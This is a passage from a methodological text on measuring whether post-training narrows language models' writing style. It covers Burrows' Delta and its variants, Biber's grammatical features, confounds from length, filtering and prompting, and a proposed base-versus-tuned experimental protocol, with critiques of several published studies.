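Short texts give noisy estimates of style. If a writer uses "the" for 6 per cent of words and each word is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 2.4 percentage points in a 100-word text and 1.2 in a 400-word text. A tuned model that writes 400 words would therefore look more consistent than a base model that stops after 100, even if their underlying word frequencies were the same.

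The simplest way to control for length is to cut every text to the same number of words. The minimum should suit the method, since Burrows' Delta is unreliable on very short texts. Requested lengths should also be similar, because otherwise the first 300 words from one model might be the introduction to a long essay, while 300 words from another might be a complete answer.

Qiu and colleagues removed Markdown, tables and code before counting function words. This stops symbols from distorting the counts, but a list item such as "Low cost" still lacks the articles and verbs of a full sentence. A tuned model that switches between lists and paragraphs may therefore appear to have a varied prose style. Counting only full paragraphs avoids this problem.

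Researchers also need to decide whether to keep stock openings such as "Certainly!". These make a tuned model's responses more alike, but removing them hides a pattern that post-training may have created. Readers notice lists and may well notice openings, so a study should analyse both the complete responses and the cleaned prose.

### How filters change the result

Base models sometimes drift off topic or repeat a sentence until they reach the length limit. Tuned models sometimes refuse, often in nearly the same words each time. Off-topic text makes the base model look more varied, and refusals make the tuned model look more uniform. Removing both will usually shrink the gap between the models.

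Suppose a filter discards 24 per cent of a base model's responses, the rate for OLMo 3 with unformatted examples. The discarded responses average 52 function words per 100 words and the rest average 42, with a variance of 16 within each group. The variance of all the responses is

$$16 + 0.76 \times 0.24 \times (52 - 42)^2 \approx 34$$

After filtering, the base model's variance is 16. If the tuned model's variance is also 16, the filter has removed the whole difference between them. That is correct if the discarded responses were junk, but if they were valid and just unusual, the filter has hidden a real narrowing. A language model used as the filter could wrongly discard such responses if it treats assistant-like prose as normal.

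Loops can also distort measures of vocabulary. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that post-trained models express similar content in varied wording. Loops in the base model's text could explain part of the rise in distinct sequences, because repeated sentences add length without adding new sequences.

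Researchers also need to remove the model's written-out reasoning, because it is a different kind of text from the answer. Karouzos and colleagues deleted it before computing any metric.

### A worked case: two generations of news writing

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared older base models with newer tuned models on New York Times lead paragraphs. They took the older models' texts from Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' study. They ran all the texts through the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar labels each phrase with a construction and each word with a lexical type, which describes how the word behaves grammatically.

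For each model, they pooled the labels from all its texts and computed the Shannon index,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of labels that belong to type i. The index is higher when there are more types and when their shares are more even.

The diversity of human writing was almost the same in 2023 and 2025. Human writers used the most diverse constructions, followed by the older models and then the newer ones. In lexical types, the older models scored highest, above the human writers, and the newer models had fallen well below them, so the decline started from an unusually high level. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) had already found that the human texts were not more diverse than the older models' texts in lexical types.

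Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning reduced the models' range. But several other things changed at the same time.

| | Older texts | Newer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Base versions of LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral | Tuned Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o |
| Input | Headline and first three words | Headline, first three words and detailed instructions |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | 1.05 |
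| Length limit | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Average sentence length | 18–19 tokens | 26–30 tokens |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 35–39% | 1–4% |

The settings for the older texts are the ones Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues report. Gude and colleagues list a single set of settings for all models, so it is not entirely clear whether that set applies to the older texts. If the penalties differed, the stronger penalty would have pushed the older models towards words they had not yet used, which could have raised their lexical diversity.

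The instructions may explain more of the decline, because they asked the newer models for a narrower kind of text. They told these models to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences, with no title or bullets. The base models continued from the headline until they stopped or reached the limit, so they could go past the lead into the body of an article. The lexical types most typical of the older texts include the pronouns "I", "you" and "we", which news articles use mainly in quotations, and lead paragraphs probably quote people less because they summarize the story.

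The grammar also filters out sentences it cannot analyse, which were 5 to 7 per cent of human sentences but only about 2 per cent of the newer models' sentences. If the excluded sentences had unusual structures, the results understate how diverse the human writing was.

The Shannon index also does not measure within-model spread. A model that used the same hundred constructions in the same proportions in every text would have a high pooled index, although its texts would be grammatically alike. Gude and colleagues generated one text per headline, so their data cannot show how much a model varies on the same task.

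The human scores were stable, so a change in news writing itself is an unlikely explanation. Under these instructions, the newer systems wrote leads with a narrower range of grammar than the older systems' continuations, but the results do not isolate the effect of post-training. A more direct test would compare the base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 or Mistral 7B v0.3 on the same headlines with the same settings.

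### A protocol for one base and tuned pair

For a pair such as the Olmo 3 base model and Olmo 3 Instruct, a suitable design has four conditions, each differing from the one before it in a single respect.

| Condition | Input | Change from the previous condition |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | First 150 words of a human text | |
| Tuned, plain | The same 150 words | Training |
| Tuned, chat | The same words in a chat template, with an instruction to continue | Interface |
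| Tuned, request | A short request for a text on the same subject, in a chat template | No human text to imitate |

1. Choose 240 human texts of at least 450 words: 60 news reports, 60 short stories, 60 explanatory articles and 60 personal essays. All should postdate the models' training data. The first 150 words of each text serve as the prompt and the next 300 as the human comparison.
2. Generate 24 responses per text in each condition, at temperature 1 with no top-p limit or repetition penalty. Ask for about 400 words in the two chat conditions, and set the same limit of 700 tokens everywhere. This gives 23,040 responses.
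3. Save the complete responses, then make a cleaned copy without reasoning, Markdown or stock openings. Discard refusals, loops and responses with fewer than 300 words of prose, using the same written rules for both models. Cut the rest to 300 words.
4. Keep the first 16 valid responses in each condition, and drop any human text for which a condition has fewer than 16. If 200 texts remain, the final collection has 12,800 responses and 3.84 million words.
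5. Ask two people who do not know which model wrote what to check 200 discarded responses. Report the discard rate for each condition and genre, and repeat the analysis with only the length rule in place.
6. Repeat the experiment on 50 of the human texts with each model's recommended settings. If the gap between the models changes substantially, report both results.

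## Measuring with function words and Burrows' Delta

Researchers can use Burrows' Delta to measure how far apart comparable texts from a base model and its tuned version are in style. Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is the best-established tool for this in literary studies. It compares how often two texts use the most common words, most of which are function words. Unlike the seven-class profile in Qiu and colleagues' study of 18 models, Delta keeps a separate rate for each word.

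Burrows designed Delta to rank candidate authors by how close their writing is to a disputed text. The closest candidate is the most likely author, and the exact distance matters little. A study of narrowing depends on the distances themselves, so it needs a scale that stays the same across models.

### How to calculate Delta

1. Choose the most frequent words in a reference corpus, which is the collection of texts that sets the scale. Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, gives 50 to 1,000 words as the range for Burrows' method.
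2. Count each of these words in each text and convert the counts to rates, such as occurrences per 1,000 words.
3. Standardize each rate. Subtract the word's mean rate in the reference corpus, then divide by the standard deviation of its rate across the reference texts. The result is a z-score.
4. For each word, take the absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores. Delta is the average of these differences.

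For n words, let $f_i(T)$ be the rate of word i in text T, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be its reference mean and standard deviation. The Delta between texts S and T is

$$\Delta(S,T)=\frac{|z_1(S)-z_1(T)|+\cdots+|z_n(S)-z_n(T)|}{n},\quad\text{where } z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Without the third step, a few very common words would dominate the distances. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* that, for a collection of novels, words ranked below about 100th in frequency had almost no influence on unstandardized distances.

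The table gives an example with three words and three texts, two by a model (A and B) and one by a person (C). Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Reference mean | Standard deviation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 8 | 68 (1.0) | 64 (0.5) | 52 (−1.0) |
| "of" | 30 | 6 | 33 (0.5) | 36 (1.0) | 24 (−1.0) |
| "I" | 15 | 10 | 5 (−1.0) | 10 (−0.5) | 35 (2.0) |

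The z-scores of A and B differ by 0.5 on every word, so their Delta is 0.5. A and C differ by 2.0, 1.5 and 3.0, which gives a Delta of 2.17.

Subtracting one z-score from another cancels the reference mean, leaving $|f_i(S)-f_i(T)|/\sigma_i$ for each word. Once the word list is fixed, the reference corpus affects Delta only through its standard deviations.

### Delta as a probability

Burrows did not derive his formula from a statistical model. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, supplied one in 2006, and Argamon developed the idea in a paper of 2008. They assume that an author's rate for each word follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the author's typical rate $m_i$ and falls away exponentially on both sides. If the words vary independently, the log probability that this author would produce a text T is

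$$\log P(T)=\text{constant}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|f_i(T)-m_i|}{b_i}$$

where $b_i$ sets how widely the rate of word i varies. If $b_i$ is proportional to the reference standard deviation, the sum is proportional to Delta. The author with the smallest Delta is then the one most likely to have produced the text.

Stein and Argamon acknowledge that word rates are not really independent. Their model also assumes that every author varies by the same amount around a personal average, which is awkward for research on whether post-training has changed the amount of variation.

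A researcher can measure that change with the same statistical model, because the best estimate of $b_i$ under a Laplace distribution is the mean absolute deviation from the median. For each word, this means finding the language model's median rate, averaging its texts' absolute deviations from that median, and dividing by the reference standard deviation. Averaging Delta over pairs of texts is closely related and fits the definition of within-model spread more directly.

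Argamon's later version, Quadratic Delta, replaces the Laplace distribution with a normal distribution and the absolute differences with squared ones. Evert and colleagues explain that this allows a formal test, because under certain assumptions Quadratic Delta's values follow a chi-squared distribution when one author wrote both texts. In their experiments, however, it was no better than Burrows' version with up to about 500 words and less robust with more. The test's p-values are also unlikely to be accurate for model outputs, because word rates are correlated.

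### Cosine Delta and the loss of scale

Cosine Delta uses the same z-scores but compares their pattern. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow in n-dimensional space and measures the angle between two arrows, usually as one minus its cosine:

$$\Delta_{\cos}(S,T)=1-\frac{\sum_i z_i(S)\,z_i(T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(T)^2}}$$

Cosine Delta is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 2 for arrows that point in opposite directions. In the example, it is 0.18 for A and B and 1.95 for A and C.

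For identifying novelists, Cosine Delta is usually the better choice. In 2015, Evert and colleagues tested versions of Delta on three collections of novels, in English, French and German, each containing three novels by each of 25 authors. They had an algorithm sort each collection into 25 groups and scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance groupings and 1 for a perfect match with the real authors. Cosine Delta beat the other versions whether they used 10 words or 10,000, and it scored above 0.9 over a wide range of word counts.

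In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) trace the improvement to the step that gives every arrow the same length. They conclude that an author's identity lies much more in the pattern of deviations across many words than in the size of those deviations.

This step discards the information that a study of narrowing needs. The next table shows how the two measures change when post-training affects A and B differently.

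| Change to texts A and B | Burrows' Delta | Cosine Delta |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Every deviation from the reference mean halves | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "the" rises by 16 and "of" by 12 per 1,000 words in both texts | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the texts become twice as similar, but Cosine Delta stays the same. In the third, both texts move the same distance from the human average without getting closer to each other, yet Cosine Delta falls by almost 90 per cent. A researcher who used it to measure spread could miss a real narrowing or mistake a shared shift in style for one. Cosine Delta is suitable for deciding which model wrote a text, but Burrows' Delta is safer for measuring how much a model's writing varies.

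### Why the reference must be fixed

In authorship research, scholars commonly standardize texts against the collection under study. This can hide the whole effect of post-training.

Suppose two typical texts by a base model differ by 8 occurrences of "the", 6 of "of" and 10 of "I" per 1,000 words. With the standard deviations in the example, their Delta is 1.0. After tuning, two typical texts differ by half as much, like A and B, and their Delta is 0.5. If the researcher instead standardizes the tuned texts with their own standard deviations, which are also half as large (4, 3 and 5), the Delta between A and B is 1.0, the same as for the base model, and no longer shows the narrowing.

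When word rates are standardized using the mean and standard deviation of the same texts being compared, the average squared difference between two z-scores is exactly 2 for every word, however much the texts vary. The average absolute difference is about 1.13 if the rates are normally distributed. An average Delta calculated this way therefore contains almost no information about how much the texts vary.

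Standardizing the base and tuned texts together is better, since both models then share a scale. But adding a third model changes that scale. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, warn that the distance between two authors therefore depends on every other text in the corpus. Two studies of the same base and tuned models could report different amounts of narrowing if only one also included GPT-4.

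The reference should instead be a fixed set of human texts from outside the experiment. For the protocol in the previous section, this could be several hundred texts in each of the four genres, cut to 300 words like the model outputs. Each genre should have its own standard deviations, because Stein and Argamon's analysis implies that Delta is only appropriate for documents of one well-defined type. The word list should also come from the reference texts. If researchers publish the list and the standard deviations, others can measure new models on the same scale.

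### How much text Delta needs

Model responses are often a few hundred words long, far too short for conventional uses of Delta. In *Does Size Matter?*, Eder (2010) drew samples of 500 to 20,000 words from each of 63 English novels and recorded how often Delta identified the author. Results were poor below 5,000 words and "simply disastrous" below 3,000. Latin prose needed only about 2,500 words.

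In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, Eder later tested 100 English novels by 33 authors and found that the amount of text needed depends on the book. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough to identify Henry James as the author of *The Ambassadors*, while no amount of text was enough to identify Robert Louis Stevenson as the author of *Catriona*. Savoy still describes attribution as difficult for texts well under 5,000 words.

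These thresholds apply to identifying the author of one text from a long list of candidates. A study of stylistic spread can use noisier distances, since it averages them over thousands of pairs. But averaging does not cancel out the noise, because chance differences in word counts always make two texts look further apart.

We can easily estimate the size of this effect with a hypothetical source that draws each word independently and always uses "the", "of" and "I" at the reference rates in the example. Its texts differ only by chance, but their average Delta is above zero.

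| Length of each text | Average Delta from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 300 words | 1.53 |
| 1,000 words | 0.84 |
| 5,000 words | 0.37 |

The Delta of 0.5 between A and B is only slightly more than chance would produce if the texts are 5,000 words long, and much less than chance would produce if they are 300 words long. Both comparisons use standard deviations suited to long texts. A reference corpus of 300-word texts would have larger standard deviations and so give lower Delta values, but chance would still account for much of the distance.

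Noise also makes narrowing look smaller than it is. Suppose the underlying rate of "the" has a standard deviation of 8 per 1,000 words across a base model's responses and 4 across the tuned model's. Chance variation in a 300-word response has a standard deviation of about 13.7. The observed standard deviations are then 15.9 and 14.3, so a 50% drop in the underlying spread shows up as a drop of only about 10%.

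Short texts also limit the number of useful words. A word that occurs once per 1,000 words is missing from about three quarters of 300-word responses, so its rate in a single response mostly reflects chance. For responses this short, a list of about 50 words is probably more informative than the longer lists used for novels.

### Pooling short outputs

A common solution is to join short texts into longer samples. Eder tested this by building 8,192-word samples from chunks that ranged from 4,096 pairs of words to two long passages. Every chunk size worked acceptably. Eder cautioned that very short poems might behave differently because their language is compressed.

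*GPT-3 vs. Delta. Applying stylometry to large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers asked four sizes of GPT-3 to imitate ten English novelists. The outputs averaged only 330 tokens, so the researchers repeated each request and pooled the results into samples of about 5,000 words. Using Cosine Delta and 150 frequent words, they attributed 83.5 per cent of the novelists' own passages to the right author, but only 16.8 per cent of the GPT-3 samples were closest to the author they were meant to imitate. The GPT-3 samples mostly grouped together, regardless of the author requested.

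Pooling was reasonable in that experiment because each sample represented one requested voice. The result suggests that GPT-3's writing varied little across requested voices compared with how much it differed from the novelists' writing. It does not show how much individual outputs varied within each voice.

Pooling responses reduces the within-model variation that the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a base model uses "the" 40 times per 1,000 words in half of its responses and 80 times in the other half, while the tuned model always uses it 60 times. Both models average 60, but the standard deviation across responses is 20 for the base model and 0 for the tuned model. If the researcher joins random sets of 16 responses, the base model's standard deviation falls to 5. The pooled samples therefore understate a difference between the models that a reader of individual responses would notice.

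A better method keeps the responses separate and estimates how much of the distance between them is due to chance. For each model and prompt, the researcher can pool the words of all 16 responses and randomly draw artificial 300-word responses from the pool. These differ from one another only by chance. With Quadratic Delta, the researcher can subtract the average distance between artificial responses from the average distance between real ones, because variances from independent sources add. In the earlier example with "the", this would recover the true standard deviations of 8 and 4.

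The correction is approximate. Eder found that continuous passages from a novel gave worse and more scattered results than the same number of words drawn from it at random, perhaps because narrative and dialogue use different words. So some of the variation left after the subtraction will come from shifts in word use within a response.

### From distances to a spread, a tree and a test

Each model's 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. The within-model spread is the average Delta of these pairs, averaged again over prompts. The between-model distance is the average Delta of the 256 pairs that combine one model's response to a prompt with the other model's response to the same prompt, also averaged over prompts.

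Literary scholars more often present Deltas as a dendrogram, a tree diagram that joins similar texts. The usual method, average linkage, first joins the two closest texts, then repeatedly joins the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. In the three-text example, A and B join at a height of 0.5. C is 2.17 from A and 2.0 from B, so it joins them at the average, 2.08.

A dendrogram is useful for checking whether texts group by model, prompt or genre. It is less useful for comparing spread, because readers have to judge the heights of many branches by eye. The clustering algorithm also produces a tree even when the distances are mostly noise. Eder found that attribution was slightly less accurate with cluster analysis or multidimensional scaling than with Delta alone. Multidimensional scaling places texts on a flat map so that the distances between points approximate the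 Deltas between texts.

Neither diagram shows whether a difference is statistically significant. Iakovlev and Littvay use two-sample t-tests to compare Delta scores between two groups of political texts. A t-test assumes independent observations, so it is unsuitable for a list of pairwise Deltas, which are not independent.

The researcher can avoid this problem by computing one number for each prompt, the base model's spread minus the tuned model's. If post-training had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can therefore flip the signs at random 10,000 times and count how often the average is at least as large as the real one. Resampling the prompts gives a confidence interval for the size of the narrowing. Both results apply only to the pair of models tested.

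### Finding the words responsible

A researcher can trace any Delta distance back to particular words, which is an advantage over measures based on neural networks. In the example, "I" contributes 3.0 of the 6.5 points that separate A from C, or 46 per cent. "The" contributes 31 per cent and "of" 23 per cent.

Pronin and Kazartsev extend this breakdown to other versions of Delta, including a new one called Rank-Turbulence Delta. It replaces each word's score with its rank within the text. The contribution of a word with rank $r_1$ in one text and $r_2$ in the other is proportional to

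$$\left|\frac{1}{r_1^{\alpha}}-\frac{1}{r_2^{\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

where the researcher chooses α. When α is 1, a move from rank 2 to rank 4 counts about seven times as much as a move from rank 100 to rank 200. Smaller values of α give less common words more influence, and these worked best in the researchers' tests. On 639 Russian literary works by 89 authors, Rank-Turbulence Delta identified authors about as accurately as Cosine Delta.

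Pronin and Kazartsev also checked whether the breakdown is stable. They listed the 30 words that contributed most to the distance between Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, then repeated the analysis with 2,800 frequent words instead of 3,000. The overlap between the two lists, as a share of all the words on either, was 0.94 for Burrows' Delta and 0.88 for the rank-based version.

Ranks are less suitable for measuring spread, because a word's rate can change without changing its rank. If the rates in the example are divided by their standard deviations, all three texts rank "the" first, "of" second and "I" third. The Rank-Turbulence distances between them are therefore zero, even though C uses "I" seven times as often as A. With hundreds of words, ranks change more easily, but small differences in rate can still leave them unchanged. The word-by-word breakdown of Burrows' Delta includes these differences.

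To find which words account for a narrowing, a researcher can average each word's contribution over all pairs of base responses, do the same for the tuned responses, and subtract the tuned average from the base average. Suppose the average Delta over 50 words falls from 1.1 to 0.8, a total fall of 15 across the 50 words. If "I", "my", "me", "you" and "your" account for 9 of that 15, most of the narrowing is in how the model refers to itself and the reader. It may only have stopped telling stories in the first person. A fall spread evenly over articles, prepositions and conjunctions would be better evidence of a general change in style.

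The researcher should also check whether each word became rarer, because a word that a model almost never uses has little room to vary. This may have affected *GPT-3 vs. Delta*, which looked for GPT-3's distinctive habits among the words with the least variable z-scores. GPT-3 used all of the words identified this way less than the novelists did, including "not" and "might" for the largest model. Selecting words for low variability favours rare words, so finding no overused words is weak evidence that GPT-3 had none.

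### What researchers have found with Delta

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes the clearest Delta-based claim that language models have a narrower style than people. O'Sullivan analysed an existing collection of stories of 150 to 500 words, all written in response to two prompts about a person who falls in love with an artificial human. Crowdworkers wrote 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. He calculated Burrows' Delta from the 100 most frequent words, then drew a dendrogram with average linkage and a map with multidimensional scaling.

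Stories by the same model clustered tightly within a broader group of machine-written texts, while the human stories were much more scattered. GPT-4's stories clustered more tightly than GPT-3.5's, a few of which appeared among the human stories.

The shared prompts make the comparison fair, but the human texts are scattered because many different people wrote them, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4 is more repetitive than an individual person.

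O'Sullivan bases his conclusions on the two diagrams and reports no average distances or significance tests. The stories are also far shorter than Eder's thresholds, and they vary in length. Chance variation in word rates is about 1.8 times as large in a 150-word story as in a 500-word one, which could make a group of shorter stories look more scattered. Because the plots are so similar, the 100 most frequent words probably include some content words, such as "human" and "love", so part of the clustering may reflect how closely each writer followed the prompt.

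O'Sullivan suggests that better training data and architecture made GPT-4 more consistent than GPT-3.5, but this cannot be tested with his data. The collection covers three older tuned models and has no stories by their base versions, so the role of post-training is unknown.

Delta also separates tuned models from one another. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compares hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. A random tenth of the ChatGPT texts had a Delta of 0.92 from the whole ChatGPT collection and 1.49 from the Gemini collection. A tenth of the Gemini texts had a Delta of 0.84 from the Gemini collection and 1.45 from the ChatGPT collection.

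The two chatbots clearly differed, but part of the difference was in vocabulary. ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "sugar", and Rudnicka included content words like these in the calculation. She does not say which texts she used for standardization, so the figures cannot be compared with Deltas from other studies. The similar values of 0.92 and 0.84 also do not show whether either chatbot is more uniform than its base model.

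Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, come closer to testing the effect of training. They trained versions of Mistral 7B to write like the Russian diarist Mikhail Prishvin. They trained one version on his diary entries using LoRA, which trains less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters. They trained another using DPO, with a real entry by Prishvin as the preferred text and an entry from a mixed set of diarists as the rejected one.

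They cut eleven datasets, including real diaries and imitations by other models, to 6,000 tokens each and compared them. Burrows' Delta could not distinguish the LoRA version's imitations from real diaries, but it easily distinguished the DPO version's. Cosine Delta did worse overall with single words, scoring 0.12 on the adjusted Rand index against 0.53 for Burrows' Delta. It did best, at 0.70, with three-word sequences. These scores are rough because there were only eleven datasets, but they suggest that Cosine Delta's success with novels may not carry over to model outputs.

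The DPO result shows that two training methods can produce different word frequencies. It does not show that either method narrowed the model's style, because the researchers pooled the entries in each dataset and included no text by the original Mistral 7B.

No published study appears to have used Delta to compare a base model with its tuned version on the same prompts. Studies that have made this comparison, such as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), have used broader sets of linguistic features.

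## Measuring with grammar, vocabulary and punctuation counts

Function words capture only part of a text's grammar. For example, "The council moved the library because its roof was getting worse" could be rewritten as "The council announced the relocation of the library, citing the deterioration of its roof". The second version turns two events into nouns and adds a clause that begins with "citing". A function-word count would show more uses of "the" and "of" and the loss of "because", but it would not identify either construction.

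In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 linguistic features for comparing registers, which are varieties of language suited to particular situations, such as conversation or academic writing. His features include nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "relocation"), present participial clauses ("citing the deterioration of its roof"), agentless passives ("the library was moved"), contractions and average word length. Software labels the grammar of each sentence, counts the features and converts most counts to rates per 1,000 words. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* gives 400 tokens as the minimum length for stable rates, which many model responses reach.

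### Biber's dimensions

Many of these features are correlated. Texts with many contractions also tend to have many uses of "you" and few long words. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping correlated features, to reduce his features to six main dimensions.

| Dimension | A high score means | Features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved rather than informational | Contractions, "I" and "you", verbs such as "think" |
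| 2 | Narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns, present participial clauses |
| 3 | Explicit rather than dependent on the situation | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalizations, paired phrases |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Infinitives, "will", "must", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Agentless passives, past participial clauses |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | "That" clauses after verbs, demonstratives |

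A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its standardized feature rates. On the first dimension, contractions have a weight of about 0.9 and nouns −0.8, so a chatty email scores high and an encyclopedia entry scores low. A researcher can describe a model's writing as more informational than a person's, which is easier to interpret than a list of 67 separate feature differences.

### Six models from 2024

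*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) measured 66 of Biber's features in text from six models that were current in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, which covered academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. Each model wrote a continuation of the first passage, which the researchers compared with the second. The tuned models were also told to match the style, tone and diction of the first passage. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 human texts had continuations by all six models.

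All four tuned models overused the same four constructions. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o. The effect size is a paired Cohen's d, the average difference between model and human passages divided by a standard deviation.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "citing the deterioration of its roof" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
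| "That" clause as subject | "the dog that bit me" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalization | "relocation" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "the roof and the walls" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

The tuned models used participial clauses two to five times as often as human writers did, and nominalizations one and a half to two times as often. Reinhart and colleagues describe the result as a dense, noun-heavy style that appears even when the models are continuing informal text. The Llama 3 base models used these features at close to human rates. Size made little difference, as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama had similar profiles.

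The tuned models differed from people in opposite directions on some features. Both GPT-4o models used fewer coordinated clauses than people did, but more words such as "barely" and "nearly". The tuned Llama models used more coordinated clauses than people and fewer of those words.

Vocabulary also changed. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often. Other researchers have traced this kind of overuse to preference data. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs, so its overuse was widespread. But a high ratio can also come mostly from a single text. Llama 3 8B's base version used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, mainly because one output repeated the name 308 times. Researchers who count words should therefore also report how many texts contain each word.

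Single words are also tied to particular topics and models. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek looked for a more general pattern, according to Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*. They asked base and tuned models to complete medical abstracts, then looked up the origins of the words that became more common after tuning. With few exceptions, tuning moved the models towards words of Romance origin, which often sound more formal in English.

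### What the classifiers add

Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the source of a passage from the rates of 66 features. It identified the correct source out of seven (the human writers and six models) 66 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for random guessing. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2 per cent of model texts as human.

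They also trained separate classifiers to distinguish human writing from each model's. Random forests typically reached 93 to 98 per cent accuracy. Lasso logistic regression, which adds up weighted feature rates, did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75 per cent on the Llama base models. Random forests were also less accurate on the base models than on the tuned ones.

Reinhart and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to combinations of features, which a weighted sum ignores. The gap could also arise because base models match the human average on a feature but vary more or less around it. A decision tree can detect this difference by setting one threshold above the average and another below it, whereas a weighted sum mostly detects differences in averages.

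The classifiers transferred poorly to a new genre. When the researchers tested them on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5, those trained on base models scored 50 per cent, the level of chance, and those trained on tuned models did better. Tuned models from different companies therefore seem to share some habits that base models lack.

Asking a model to continue a human text favours base models. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues avoided this in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (2026) by using texts that models had written from a title alone. They computed Biber features for 467,985 texts by people and 11 older models in eight genres. The noun-heavy style was again stronger in chat models, and human writing often clustered with base models.

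Genre mattered more than the source in that collection. News by different models was more alike than news and poetry by the same model. If the base and tuned models in a study wrote even slightly different mixtures of genres, researchers could mistake the effect of genre for an effect of training.

### A shift in average style is not a loss of variety

Suppose people use 10 nominalizations per 1,000 words in fiction, 25 in news and 40 in academic writing. The table compares these rates with those of three imaginary models.

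| Writer | Fiction | News | Academic | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Model A | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Model B | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Model C | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |

Model A writes more densely than people but varies just as much between genres. Model B matches the human average but has only a third of the human range. Model C doubles every human rate, which also doubles the range. Only model B has become less varied, but comparing averages would flag only A and C.

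Reinhart and colleagues found that the average style of tuned Llama 3 is further from human writing than that of its base version. They did not test whether the tuned model's texts differ less from one another. Readers could easily think they did, because the abstract refers to a struggle to "match human stylistic variation".

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* comes closer to measuring variety. It standardizes each of the 67 Biber features against a fixed human corpus and adds up their variances, so human writing scores about 67. Seven tuned models, including Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, generally scored below the human level in four registers (academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news) but scored above it in conversation. The models also overused nominalizations and participial clauses in almost every case, so a loss of variety and a shift in average feature use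 can occur together.

That comparison includes no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training reduced the variance. Each text also had a different prompt, so the variance reflects how a model responds to different tasks within a register and is weak evidence of how much its answers to one prompt vary. Gude and colleagues' finding that newer tuned models use less varied grammar has the same limit.

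The evidence for lost variety is also uneven across features and genres. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* that ChatGPT adjusted its style between encyclopedia entries and college essays but favored nouns over verbs in both. In Rallapalli and colleagues' data, the most useful feature for recognizing model text was the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. People and models had similar average ratios, but the ratios varied less among the human texts. The model texts, however, came from 11 models and several sampling methods.

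Researchers can test for lost variety by comparing variances directly. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) does this with Levene's test, on human texts before and after a language model rewrites them. The test replaces each value with its distance from the centre of its group, then checks whether the average distance differs between groups. To compare base and tuned models, researchers should first calculate these distances separately for each prompt, because differences between genres would otherwise hide the variation within a model.

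### A benchmark based on two halves of a human text

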